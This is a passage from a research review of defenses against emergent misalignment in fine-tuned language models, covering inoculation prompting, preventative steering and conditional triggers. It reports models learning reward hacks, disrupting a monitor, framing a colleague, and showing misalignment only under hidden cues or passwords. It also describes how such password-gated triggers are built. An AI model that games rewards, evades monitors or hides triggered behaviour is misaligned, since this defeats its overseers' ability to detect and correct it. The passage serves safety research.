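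In preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues, protection against cheating and toxicity also weakened as training went on. The two-weight model doesn't predict this, since in case (c) neither weight changes, no matter how long training lasts. Wichers and colleagues suspect that long training overrides what the instruction originally meant to the model.

The biggest practical limit is that the developer has to foresee the habit and describe it. This is easy for code that only passes one test, but harder for subtle cheating that looks like honest work, because a general request to cheat may not elicit the particular tricks in the data. A developer who could describe those tricks precisely might also be able to filter them out or fix the grading. Inoculation is most useful when the developer knows what kind of flaw the data has but can't easily remove it.

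### Reinforcement learning

In all these experiments, the training answers were fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. An instruction that allows cheating therefore also changes the training data. The model cheats more often from the start and gets rewarded for it sooner, so we should not expect inoculation to prevent the cheating itself. It might still stop the cheating from leading to broader misalignment.

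MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested inoculation prompting in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Their models learned reward hacks on coding tasks and then became misaligned in unrelated tests. When the training prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable, the models still learned to hack, but broad misalignment fell.

A smaller test on an open model did not clearly reproduce the benefit. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained Olmo 7B on programming problems that it could pass by cheating, such as by ending the program before the tests ran. They did one run with each of six endings to the system prompt, ranging from a request to hack to a statement that hacking is misaligned. The model learned to hack in every run, soonest when asked to and latest when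 told not to. But on two of the misalignment tests, disrupting a monitor and framing a colleague, the highest rates came from runs with inoculation prompts.

This is weak evidence against the method. Each prompt had only one run, and there was little misalignment to prevent, since the rate averaged only about 4% across all the tests in a comparable run from the main experiments. The training also penalized drift from the original model, and Golechha and colleagues came to think this penalty reduces emergent misalignment. Still, it shows that a result from one company's training setup may not carry over to another.

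### Keeping the wanted trait

Because the instruction accompanies every example, the training data doesn't show the model which of its new habits to tie to the instruction. The model may drop a wanted trait along with the unwanted one, as GPT-4.1 partly did with capitals. In one case from Wichers and colleagues, inoculating against playfulness also kept the model from learning empathy. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports that inoculation suppresses accompanying traits more strongly when the loss covers the prompt's tokens as well as the answer's.

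*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly et al., 2026) proposes a fix called stratified inoculation. It requires a few clean examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. The developer gives these examples ordinary prompts and adds the inoculation prompt only to the rest.

In the two-weight model, this solves the problem completely. For the wanted trait, the inoculated examples require w + v = 1 and the clean ones require w = 1, so training ends at w = 1 and v = 0. For the unwanted trait, the clean examples require w = 0 instead, so training ends at w = 0 and v = 1. Training eventually reaches this result with any share of clean examples, but it is slow when the share is small. Raising the share from 5% to 25% makes the slowest part of training nearly five times as fast.

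Dymkiewicz and colleagues used these same percentages in each of six setups. Clean examples made up 5% of the data, and repeating them brought their share of the training run to 25%. The setups, such as French answers in capitals, resembled those for inoculation adapters. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues give examples of the ordinary prompts in an earlier post. Those for the French data included requests for a supportive assistant and a fact about snow leopards. Others contradicted the inoculation prompt, for example with a request for lowercase letters.

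On average, the models kept more of the wanted trait than after standard inoculation, and they showed less of the unwanted trait under prompts that didn't ask for it. Repeating the clean examples without changing their prompts helped less, so changing the prompts also contributed. A short training run on the clean examples alone taught much less of the wanted trait, and a long one badly degraded the answers in some setups.

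The developer's filter doesn't need to be perfect, but the safest rule is to inoculate every example that isn't clearly clean. Putting the inoculation prompt on clean examples by mistake did little damage. Leaving it off flawed examples quickly brought back the unwanted trait, because those examples are then in case (a). The researchers introduced these errors at random, whereas a real filter might consistently miss the subtlest flaws.

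As with inoculation adapters, directly asking for the unwanted behavior can produce it even after stratified inoculation. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation increased compliance with such requests. Dubiński and colleagues found hidden triggers, which a later section covers.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried to make the unwanted trait appear only when a prompt contained a rare password. They added the password to the inoculation prompt on flawed examples and trained the model to behave well when the password was missing or wrong. The right password then brought out far more of the trait than any alternative they tried. In some setups, it brought out part of the trait even without the inoculation prompt. A company could delete the password from users' messages, but this wouldn't stop someone who had the weights.

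Skills can also become tied to the prompt. A model that learns to code while acting as a cheater needs to keep the coding skill when it stops cheating. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, models mostly kept their math skill when the prompt changed. Keeping a skill is probably easiest when the conditional behavior is unrelated to it, such as writing in capital letters. It may be harder when the behavior is part of how the model solves the problem. For example, a model that learned a task while writing out every step may do worse when prompted for only the answer.

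### Comparison with other defenses

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared inoculation with defenses that a company could apply to customers' fine-tuning jobs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The table shows averages across the four datasets. "Broad" is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, and "narrow" is the percentage on questions like those in the training data.

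| Defense | Broad, 7B | Broad, 32B | Narrow, 7B | Narrow, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 30.3 | 35.7 | 44.4 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 4.5 | 34.6 | 31.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 2.8 | 19.2 | 18.7 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 0.6 | 22.8 | 13.1 |
| Random ordinary data | 2.2 | 5.2 | 35.5 | 41.2 |
| Selected ordinary data | 1.0 | 4.5 | 36.3 | 40.7 |

The last two defenses mix in ordinary examples amounting to 5% of the customer's data. The selected examples exclude refusals and are much less likely under deliberately misaligned models than under an aligned model.

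Inoculation did poorly on the smaller model but about as well as the selected data on the larger one. Perhaps the instruction brings out less misalignment in a small model. The comparison also somewhat favors the other methods, because Kaczér and colleagues tuned those methods' settings on the 7B model but tried only one inoculation prompt. Each score comes from a single run.

Kaczér and colleagues count the survival of the narrow behavior as a success, since a defense should not block what the customer is trying to teach. The selected data did best overall by this measure. A company that also wants to prevent bad medical advice would prefer steering or the KL penalty.

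But the KL penalty can also prevent harmless learning. In one test, the models had to simplify algebra in which the operator symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols, and inoculation reached 34–38%. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0–1%. On questions in Faroese, a more realistic new skill, neither defense hurt performance.

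Reinforcement learning on ordinary math problems raised the accuracy of a 3B model from 66% to 91%, and adding the inoculation prompt made no difference. Strong preventative steering reduced accuracy to 38%. This test measured only math accuracy, so it doesn't show whether inoculation prevents misalignment in reinforcement learning.

Mixing in ordinary data changes the model's default behavior directly, by adding examples of good behavior under ordinary prompts. The developer doesn't have to describe the harmful behavior or attach a cue. Stratified inoculation also includes clean examples under ordinary prompts, but it pairs the flawed examples with an inoculation prompt so that they affect behavior under that prompt instead of the default.

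## What the gradients show about steering and inoculation

Preventative steering left the least broad misalignment of the defenses that Kaczér and colleagues compared. *Inoculation Prompting* describes it as a variant of inoculation prompting that adds a vector to the model's activations instead of using a prompt. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues compared the two methods' gradients in *Shifting the Gradient* and found that the methods protect a model in different ways.

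### How preventative steering works

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering in 2025. Grant and colleagues follow their recipe for computing the vector, here for a trait they call "evil":

1. The model answers a set of questions twice, once under a system prompt that tells it to be evil and once under "You are a helpful assistant."
2. Another language model rates every answer from 0 to 100 for evil. The program keeps a pair of answers only if the first scores at least 50 and the second scores below 50.
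3. At each layer, the program averages the activations over the tokens of each answer. The trait vector t is the mean for the evil answers minus the mean for the ordinary ones.

During fine-tuning, the program adds εt to the activations at one layer for every token, where t is the trait vector and ε sets the strength. Like a security vector, the trait vector stays fixed throughout, and the developer removes it afterward.

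### Two defenses at the same cost

Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 4,681 malicious answers. One question asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, and the training answer recommends gaslighting and isolating them. The evil score is the average rating of the trained model's answers to 20 other questions.

Inoculation put a random prompt from a bank of prompts asking for cruelty and malice in front of each user message. Larger banks gave weaker protection, so bank size played the same role as the steering strength ε. To make the comparison fair, all the training answers were put in capital letters, a harmless habit that a selective defense should let the model learn. The comparison used the smallest bank that preserved at least half of this habit, which had three prompts, and the steering strength that came closest to it, ε = 2. On held-out questions, the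 evil score was 91.9 without a defense, 31.5 with inoculation and 37.5 with steering.

The table shows other settings, using the main test questions and models trained on the capitalized answers.

| Defense | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Inoculation, 10 prompts | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| Inoculation, 5 prompts | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| Inoculation, 3 prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
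| Inoculation, 1 prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| Steering, ε = 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Steering, ε = 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| Steering, ε = 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Steering, ε = 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Steering, ε = 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

Steering has a slight advantage at the gentler settings. But every setting that nearly eliminated the evil behavior also eliminated most of the capitals, so on this model much of the protection looks like reduced learning. Other models kept more of the capitals while losing the evil behavior. With a single inoculation prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's evil score fell from 93.4 to 2.5, while 83% of its letters were still capitals.

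### Which way training pushes

The first-order rule uses gradients with respect to the weights. Grant and colleagues instead used the gradient with respect to the activations, which shows how the loss would change if the activations themselves moved. Since gradient descent moves against the gradient, they computed

C = cos(−∇ₕL, t)

and averaged it over tokens. If C is positive, the training data pushes the activations toward evil, and if it is negative, the data pushes them away.

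The table gives C and the loss on the evil data for the original model before training, with each defense switched on. The last column gives the evil score after training, with the defense removed.

| Defense | C | Loss | Evil score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.0122 | 3.703 | 91.7 |
| Inoculation, 3 prompts | +0.0023 | 3.358 | 31.6 |
| Steering, ε = 2 | −0.0214 | 3.968 | 33.3 |

Inoculation nearly removes the gradient's push toward evil, while steering reverses it. The trained models differ in the same way. Without the steering vector, the steered model's activations were further from evil than the original model's, while the inoculated model's were slightly closer to it.

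Training also counteracts a random vector of the same length. But the random vector gave little protection, because the data wasn't moving the model along that direction even without the vector, so there was nothing useful to reverse.

C is indirect evidence because training directly updates the weights, not the activations. Grant and colleagues also took a single training step on each of 100 examples and measured how the activations changed. At the steered layer, steering made this change less evil for every example, and inoculation did so for 93%.

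These cosines are tiny, and at most 8% of the total change that steering makes to the gradient, measured by squared length, lies along the evil vector. The researchers changed this component directly to test whether it matters.

### Changing the push by hand

They split the push at every layer into a part along the evil vector and a remainder. They then either removed the first part or kept its size and forced it to point toward or away from evil. These runs made one pass through the data instead of three, so the scores below are not comparable to the earlier ones.

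| Defense | Push unchanged | Forced away from evil | Forced toward evil | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Inoculation | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

Forcing the push away from evil almost completely prevented the model from learning the trait. Forcing it toward evil overrode both defenses and produced an evil score of 97.7 on harmless data, although the answers became much less coherent. Without a defense, the same changes along a random direction had almost no effect. The direction of this small component therefore affects what the model learns.

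But removing the gradient component along a single activation direction did almost nothing in the undefended model, which evidently learned to be evil through other directions. The removal weakened the effect of steering without eliminating it, and made no difference to inoculation. Grant and colleagues therefore call the reversal one of several effects of steering, and say inoculation still lacks a full explanation.

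They also tried to imitate inoculation with steering, by averaging the shift that the prompts cause at each layer and adding it at all 28 layers. This protected the model well, with an evil score of 13.0. But the steered model's gradient was less similar to inoculation's (cosine 0.428) than the undefended model's was (0.665), so inoculation doesn't work like this kind of steering.

C is still useful as a test before training because it takes little compute. It correctly predicted that the evil vector would protect against sycophancy and that the sycophancy vector would barely protect against evil. It is less useful for comparing methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering shifted C about seven times as much as inoculation did, but the evil score was 55.8 after steering and 0.9 after inoculation.

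### Explaining away, and overshooting

The usual account of steering and inoculation is that the vector or prompt "explains away" the trait. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* by treating the training signal as a sum of terms, one for each concept that the preferred answers express. If a prompt already makes answers with one of these concepts more likely, training only has to supply the remainder. They describe steering, inoculation, data filtering and changes to the reward as different ways of subtracting the same term. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, they added traits such as overconfidence to 5% of the data, and both steering and inoculation greatly reduced how much the model learned these traits.

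If this account is right, the loss on evil answers should fall when the prompt or vector is present. Inoculation prompts lower this loss, but neutral prompts don't. Steering at ε = 2 raises it about as much as a random vector does. Weaker steering lowers the loss, most of all near ε = 0.75, but protection keeps improving at much higher strengths. Grant and colleagues report that the evil score falls from 63.3 at ε = 1 to 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9.

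The loss and the push are closely related. Steering adds εt at every token, so by the chain rule

dL/dε = Σ ∇ₕL · t

where the sum runs over all tokens. The loss is therefore lowest at the strength where the total push along t changes sign. Below this strength, the vector supplies evil that the data calls for. Above it, the vector supplies too much, and training compensates by making the model itself less evil.

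In the two-weight model with v frozen, w ends at 1 − v. This model therefore predicts full protection at the strength where the loss is lowest, but Qwen became quite evil at a slightly higher strength, possibly because a single vector captures only part of what makes an answer evil. Training would then have to push the model well past zero in this direction to offset what it learns in other directions.

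The toy model also predicts that steering away from a trait during training makes the trait worse, since v = −1 gives w = 2. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports this effect for emergent misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter model, where steering away from the misaligned persona raised the rate of misaligned answers from 24% to 51%.

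Overshooting may also leave a steered model more exposed to later training. With the vector switched off, Grant and colleagues found that C rose from 0.0122 before steered training to 0.0308 after it. Training this model on the same data without the vector would at first push its activations toward evil more consistently than it pushed the original model's.

### Traits the model already has

Steering and inoculation differ most when the model has already learned the trait. Grant and colleagues took a model with an evil score of 91.7 and fine-tuned it again on the same evil data. Compared with another round of undefended training, steering lowered the score by 61 points at ε = 2 and by 88 points at ε = 9. Inoculation lowered it by at most 1.6 points, whatever the number of prompts.

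Inoculation did slightly better on a model whose score started at 34.3. Single prompts lowered the score to 25.5 on average, compared with 30.3 after undefended training and 2.1 after steering.

A model that is already evil fits the evil data well, so little error is left for a prompt to remove. The toy model doesn't capture this, because it adds the effect of the cue to the default. With w = 1 and v = 1, the prediction would be 2, and training would lower w. In a real model, an instruction to be evil may change little if the model is already evil, whereas a steering vector shifts the activations either way.

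### Steering other traits

Steering works less well against hallucination. Even at ε = 9, steering only reduced Qwen's hallucination score from 99.3 to 86.0, while inoculation reduced it to 60.7.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in three models, along with a side effect. Even with the strongest steering tested, hallucination scores stayed at 70% or above. But the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Qwen2.5 7B fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, so the vector affected refusals much more than hallucination. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have damaged refusals, and steering may mainly have counteracted this damage.

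Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects, and in Llama 3.1 8B it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 8.2% to 11.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed in any of these runs, so a developer who tested only capabilities would have missed these effects.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, had more success with hallucination. They taught Qwen2.5 7B 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, which also made it more likely to invent things. Preventative steering brought hallucination back to its original level, and the model still answered 79% of questions about the new facts correctly, compared with 93% without steering. When they steered against hallucination after training, accuracy fell to 37%. Chen and Arditi steered every layer, whereas the other two groups steered only one. They also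 trained on true facts instead of invented answers. Either difference could explain the better result.

### Is any cue enough?

A rival to the explaining-away account is what Riché and Warncke call conditionalization. In case (b), part of what the model learns in the presence of a cue becomes tied to that cue, even though the cue has no behavior attached to it. If this fully explained inoculation, an irrelevant sentence would protect a model as well as a relevant one, and wanted traits would disappear along with unwanted ones.

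They tested this in seven setups, including bad medical advice, insecure code and playful answers in French. In five of the seven, irrelevant prompts, such as a statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise, suppressed some of the learned traits. The effect was strongest for the playful French answers and absent for Spanish answers in capitals, and the results for a set of coding problems were inconclusive. In several setups, even switching from one neutral system prompt to another between training and testing reduced emergent misalignment.

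Riché and Warncke also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings, which makes it harder for the model to tie its behavior to particular words. This often restored the wanted trait but usually also brought back some of the unwanted one. They still think that when inoculation works well, most of its effect is specific to the trait in the prompt.

Grant and colleagues found that irrelevant prompts gave almost no protection on this data. Models trained with neutral instructions or random facts kept at least 92% of the undefended model's evil score under every training recipe tested.

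Part of the protection depended on context. Testing the models with a different system prompt from the one used in training lowered the evil score from 31.6 to 1.2 for inoculated models and from 33.3 to 4.8 for steered models, but by only 6.7 points for models trained without a defense. Most of the evil that remained after either defense was therefore tied to the original system prompt. A relevant prompt could also suppress a trait it didn't mention. When the training answers were evil and in capitals, a single prompt about capital letters removed 82% of the evil.

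Several differences in design could explain why irrelevant prompts mattered in one study and not in the other:

- **Where the prompt goes.** Riché and Warncke often used the irrelevant sentence as the system prompt and replaced it at test time. Grant and colleagues usually put it in the user's message and left the system prompt unchanged, which preserves more of the training context. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also ran a version with a random fact as the only system prompt, tested it under another one, and saw no drop in evil.
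- **What the data shows.** Emergent misalignment, the unwanted trait in three of Riché and Warncke's setups, is a side effect of narrow training data. The answers in the other study are openly evil. Riché suggests that side effects may become conditional more easily than traits the data shows directly. The French and playful answers don't fit this explanation, since that data shows both traits.
- **How the training runs.** Grant and colleagues computed the loss on the prompt as well as the answer. When they trained on translated Spanish answers in capitals, a prompt asking for Spanish let through only 35% of the capitals, compared with 92% when they computed the loss on the answers alone. This affects how selective a relevant prompt is, but irrelevant prompts failed to protect the model either way.

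Scores against sycophancy also rose with the number of prompts, from an average of 5.6 for single fixed prompts to 41.1 for banks of three and 79.5 for banks of five. This is consistent with the rephrasing experiments, but again it doesn't explain the disagreement, because single irrelevant prompts failed as well.

Differences in cue strength might reconcile some of these results. An instruction to be cruel probably changes a model's internal state much more than a fact about Venus does, so it could act as a stronger cue for everything the model learns while it is present, including capital letters. The correlation with internal states in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* gives some support for this, but neither study of irrelevant prompts tested whether the size of the internal change predicts how much of what the model learns becomes conditional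 on the prompt.

Riché and Warncke recommend training a comparison model with an irrelevant prompt, and using unrelated system prompts for the baseline, the defended model and the test. Experiments on auxiliary tasks need the same controls. Otherwise, researchers might attribute protection to a cue that took a round of training to teach, when any fixed sentence would have given the same protection.

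## Conditional misalignment: where the harmful behavior went

If a defense moves harmful behavior away from a model's default, ordinary prompts will no longer reveal it. Dubiński and colleagues therefore used prompts that resembled the harmful training data to test three defenses against emergent misalignment: diluting the harmful data with benign data, fine-tuning on benign data afterward, and inoculation prompting. With all three, models could look aligned on ordinary questions and still misbehave when the prompt contained the right cue. The misbehavior was as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment. For example, a coding cue brought out extreme opinions and harmful advice.

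### Diluting the data and repairing the model

Most experiments used the insecure code from the original emergent misalignment study. The benign data was everyday chat with answers written by GPT-4.1. The researchers cued the model with a system prompt instructing it to put its answer in a Python string, then asked the usual questions about wishes, boredom or ruling the world.

The table also includes a dataset in which the user asks for insecure code to use in teaching. Its cue was a note saying the question was for a class.

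| Training data | Model | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
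| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

The coding prompt still brought out some misalignment when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. At the other extreme, 10% chat data was enough to remove almost all misalignment from the model's default behavior.

The two-weight model predicts this if c stands for "this looks like a coding task". The chat examples have c = 0 and a target of 0, while the insecure code has c = 1 and a target of 1. Only w = 0 and v = 1 fit both, regardless of how much of each is in the mix. So dilution is also a form of redirection, though nobody chose the cue. Mixing in selected ordinary data did best in the comparison by Kaczér and colleagues, but Dubiński and colleagues point out that this is also dilution and could hide misalignment in the same way.

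Benign training afterward worked much better than the table's other methods. In the toy model, the cued behavior would stay at half strength however long the chat training lasted, because training on insecure code alone (case (b)) ends at w = 0.5 and v = 0.5, and later chat examples can lower w but not v. But in GPT-4o, the cued behavior nearly disappeared, so training on ordinary prompts must have reduced much of it. The remaining 0.41% was concentrated in two of the eight questions.

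Some cues were ordinary requests, unlike the Python cue, which is a little contrived. DeepSeek-V3.1, trained on a mixture of chat and bad security advice, became misaligned when questions included "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner". Models can also show misalignment without the cue. In the experiment with poisonous fish recipes, GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to questions that had nothing to do with the sea, even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

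### What sets off an inoculated model

Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Eight models trained this way behaved well without a system prompt but became misaligned under several harmless ones, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." One of them, which encouraged the model to be politically incorrect, had an especially strong effect. None of these harmless prompts caused misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

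A second experiment mixed 3,000 benign examples with 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. After ordinary training, models asked for their name in that format said they were Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Tested without the prompt, seven gave Hitler's name at most 1% of the time, and one failed so badly that the researchers excluded it from later tests. When they restored the prompt, the rate was close to 100%.

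Other sentences with a similar form also brought the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so in up to 90% of answers, depending on the model. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" did so at substantial rates, even though it means the opposite of the inoculation prompt.

The control models, which were trained without inoculation, gave Hitler's name 69% of the time when asked to be funny, so inoculation didn't create that trigger. Inoculation did create the trigger in the inoculation prompt, because the control models never gave his name under it.

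The inoculation prompt strongly affected which prompts brought the persona back. When the inoculation prompt asked for answers a well-known 20th-century person might have given, the persona reappeared only under that prompt or close paraphrases. It did not reappear when "20th-century" was deleted. A developer might therefore be able to choose an inoculation prompt that leaves a narrow trigger, but two prompts are too few to show what makes a trigger narrow.

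*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* suggests one way to look for such triggers. Its experiments gave two Qwen2.5 models a range of system prompts and compared each model's internal state just before each answer with its average state during inoculated training. For emergent misalignment, the rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89 in the 7B model and 0.77 in the 14B model, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity between the prompts' texts. For a habit of writing in capitals, the correlation was at least 0.90 for the internal measure and slightly negative for text similarity. A developer could use the internal measure to rank thousands of candidate prompts and then test the top ones, but this would miss any trigger not among the candidates.

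### Training on the model's own answers

Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia and truthful, helpful answers to everything else. When Qwen3 32B had written the training answers, restoring this prompt after training made 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to general questions misaligned. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself under the same prompt, the rate was 11.6%, and harmless or opposite versions of the prompt had no effect.

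This fits case (c), since a model's own answers under a prompt leave little error to correct. The researchers also found more conditional misalignment when the training answers were less likely under the original model. However, training a model on its own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3 32B.

Written-out reasoning also seemed to help. DeepSeek trained on Qwen's wrong answers was misaligned 18.4% of the time under the inoculation prompt. With answers that Qwen wrote after reasoning, the rate was 3.1% if the training data included the reasoning and 6.3% if the researchers deleted it. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on training DeepSeek on the reasoning, perhaps because Qwen writes different answers when it reasons first.

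Both findings may help explain why inoculation worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own answers and reasoning. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75–90%, but they tested the models without the training prompt, so their results don't rule out a hidden trigger.

### Separation without benign examples

About 97% of the data in the Hitler experiment was benign, and its contrast with the rest could have taught the model to confine the persona to one format. Saxena tested whether such contrast is necessary by training only on harmful answers. Even without this contrast, the models trained on bad medical advice were misaligned almost only when the prompt contained the tag instruction.

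Adding all the available benign medical data made little difference. The models gave misaligned answers 11.8–21.8% of the time with the tag instruction and at most 0.5% without it, close to the rates for harmful data alone. The rate with the tag instruction was similar to Saxena's baseline of 9.5–23.5%, so the harmful behavior had not become weaker overall.

So fine-tuning data doesn't need benign examples to tie harm to a cue. But all three models had already been trained as assistants, and the good behavior they saw then may have supplied the contrast. Separation was also weaker for other subjects. After training on dangerous sports advice, 1.25–2.5% of answers were misaligned without the instruction, and the rate was even higher for the financial advice mentioned earlier. Saxena suggests that a model can't easily confine bad financial advice to one context because ideas such as risk and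 return are part of so much general knowledge.

Rewordings of the cue also triggered misalignment. Two rephrased versions of the tag instruction did so in 11.2% and 10.0% of Qwen's answers, about half the rate for the original. In another test, Saxena trained Qwen to begin its harmful answers with "it looks like a duck". Asking it to begin with "it quacks like a duck" then produced more misalignment (23.8%) than asking for the training phrase (17.5%). A developer who picks a rare phrase as a cue therefore can't assume that only that phrase will trigger misalignment.

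### Looking inside an inoculated model

Misbehavior under a restored prompt doesn't prove that the model had hidden misalignment, because an instruction to be evil may make any model misbehave. A small 2026 experiment fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5 14B on bad medical advice under different system prompts, then tested them on general questions. To check for this effect, it also tested the original model with the same prompts.

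| System prompt during training | Misaligned, no system prompt | Misaligned, training prompt restored | Untrained model, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 0.0% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| Neutral facts, such as Iceland having no mosquitoes | 0.4% | 22.6% | 0.2% |

When instructed to be evil, the inoculated model behaved no worse than the untrained model did under the same instruction. But the fact about mosquitoes had become a trigger for harmful behavior in the inoculated model.

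The experiment also compared the models' activations along one direction, found by subtracting the original model's average activations from those of a misaligned copy. Removing this direction from the misaligned copy cut its rate of misaligned answers from 24.9% to 3.9%. Without a system prompt, the inoculated models were far from the misaligned copy along this direction. With their training prompts restored, they moved to about halfway between the misaligned copy and a model trained on correct medical advice. They moved equally far whether the prompt was about evil or mosquitoes.

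The medical advice followed the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely answers matched the bad advice in the training data, the model inoculated with the evil prompt scored 0.05 without the prompt and 0.79 with it. A model trained without any prompt scored 0.77. The inoculated model had learned the bad advice in full but showed little of it without the prompt. This won't hold for every dataset, since the inoculated models of Tan and colleagues still wrote insecure code without their prompt.

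The neutral prompt was the more dangerous one. Facts absent from the training data, about the Sahara or the number of keys on a piano, raised misalignment to 17–25%. The untrained model gave no misaligned answers with any of these facts. A request to use complete sentences had no effect, so the model may have learned to respond to factual statements in general. Companies often put facts such as today's date or the customer's subscription in a system prompt.

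This bears on the control that Riché and Warncke recommend, which replaces the inoculation prompt with an irrelevant one. The control is useful for comparison, but passing ordinary tests isn't enough reason to deploy the resulting model.

The experiment covered one model, one dataset and a very small adapter, and the tests with new facts were added after the first results. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, some protection remained with the prompt present, which is evidence against a pure switch. Inoculation prompts also did better than placebo prompts in that paper.

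### Sealing the trigger

A developer who knows the cue can try to train the cued behavior away once it has served its purpose. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, did this with consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way in different contexts. The repair has three steps:

1. Sample 200 answers from the inoculated model without any system prompt.
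2. Put the inoculation prompt in front of the same questions, keeping the answers.
3. Fine-tune the inoculated model on these pairs for one epoch.

The repair was tested on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. The inoculation prompt for the sports data described a model that gives risky sports advice but is harmless on all other subjects. Before the repair, restoring this prompt still made 28.9–40.4% of answers to general questions misaligned. After the repair, the rate was close to zero in all three models. Fine-tuning on 200 ordinary instructions instead removed only part of the misalignment, so the pairing with the inoculation prompt mattered.

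The repair also worked on prompts that weren't part of it. Gautam, Shah and colleagues tried 17 others, including paraphrases and indirect prompts such as a request to speak as a sports professional who skips the disclaimers. In the models trained on sports advice, the paraphrases and indirect prompts produced at most 3% misalignment. In those trained on medical and financial advice, only the strongest direct request for malice still produced more than 4%. Such a request can produce misalignment even in a model with no harmful training, as the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B showed, so the remaining misalignment may have little to do with the fine-tuning.

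The repair takes very little compute, since it uses only 200 examples and one epoch. But it copies the model's default behavior to the cued context, so the default has to be good. One version filtered the 200 answers for alignment and coherence, and only about 126 passed. This suggests that the default was not uniformly good, even though few answers counted as misaligned. The filtered and unfiltered versions suppressed the trigger's effect about equally well.

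The same kind of training can also weaken other safeguards. When Gautam, Shah and colleagues used it to keep Gemma 3 27B calm after repeated rejection by a user, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 49% to 87%, apparently because the model had learned to keep cooperating under pressure. They did not report this test for the repaired inoculated models, but it would be worth running on them.

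Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven forms of consistency training on 108 deliberately misaligned models. The training usually reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking, but it increased sycophancy in most runs. They argue that it weakens bad behavior that varies from answer to answer and strengthens bad behavior that is stable. A developer who uses consistency training to seal an inoculated model should therefore check for sycophancy as well as for the trait that the trigger elicits.

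Sealing the trigger also teaches the model not to produce the unwanted behavior under that prompt, so the prompt may no longer protect the model's default behavior if more flawed data arrives later. Gautam and Shah note that a developer may want to leave the trigger open in some cases. This makes most sense between rounds of training, with the trigger sealed before release.

### Benign data can create a condition too

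Another small experiment suggests that conditional misbehavior can appear even after benign training. Qwen2.5 7B was fine-tuned on 10,000 of the benign chat examples that Dubiński and colleagues had used to repair their models. The original Qwen gave no misaligned answers to the test questions. After the benign training, 2.1% of its answers were misaligned, rising to 5.0% when the system prompt included the sentence "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." Two repeat runs gave similar results.

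Qwen's software inserts that sentence whenever the developer supplies no system prompt, so it had appeared in every training example by accident. The benign data kept earlier turns of the original conversations, so it may have contained some bad behavior. Alternatively, the fine-tuning may have eroded Qwen's safety training. Either way, the fine-tuning produced a conditional behavior without any deliberately harmful data.

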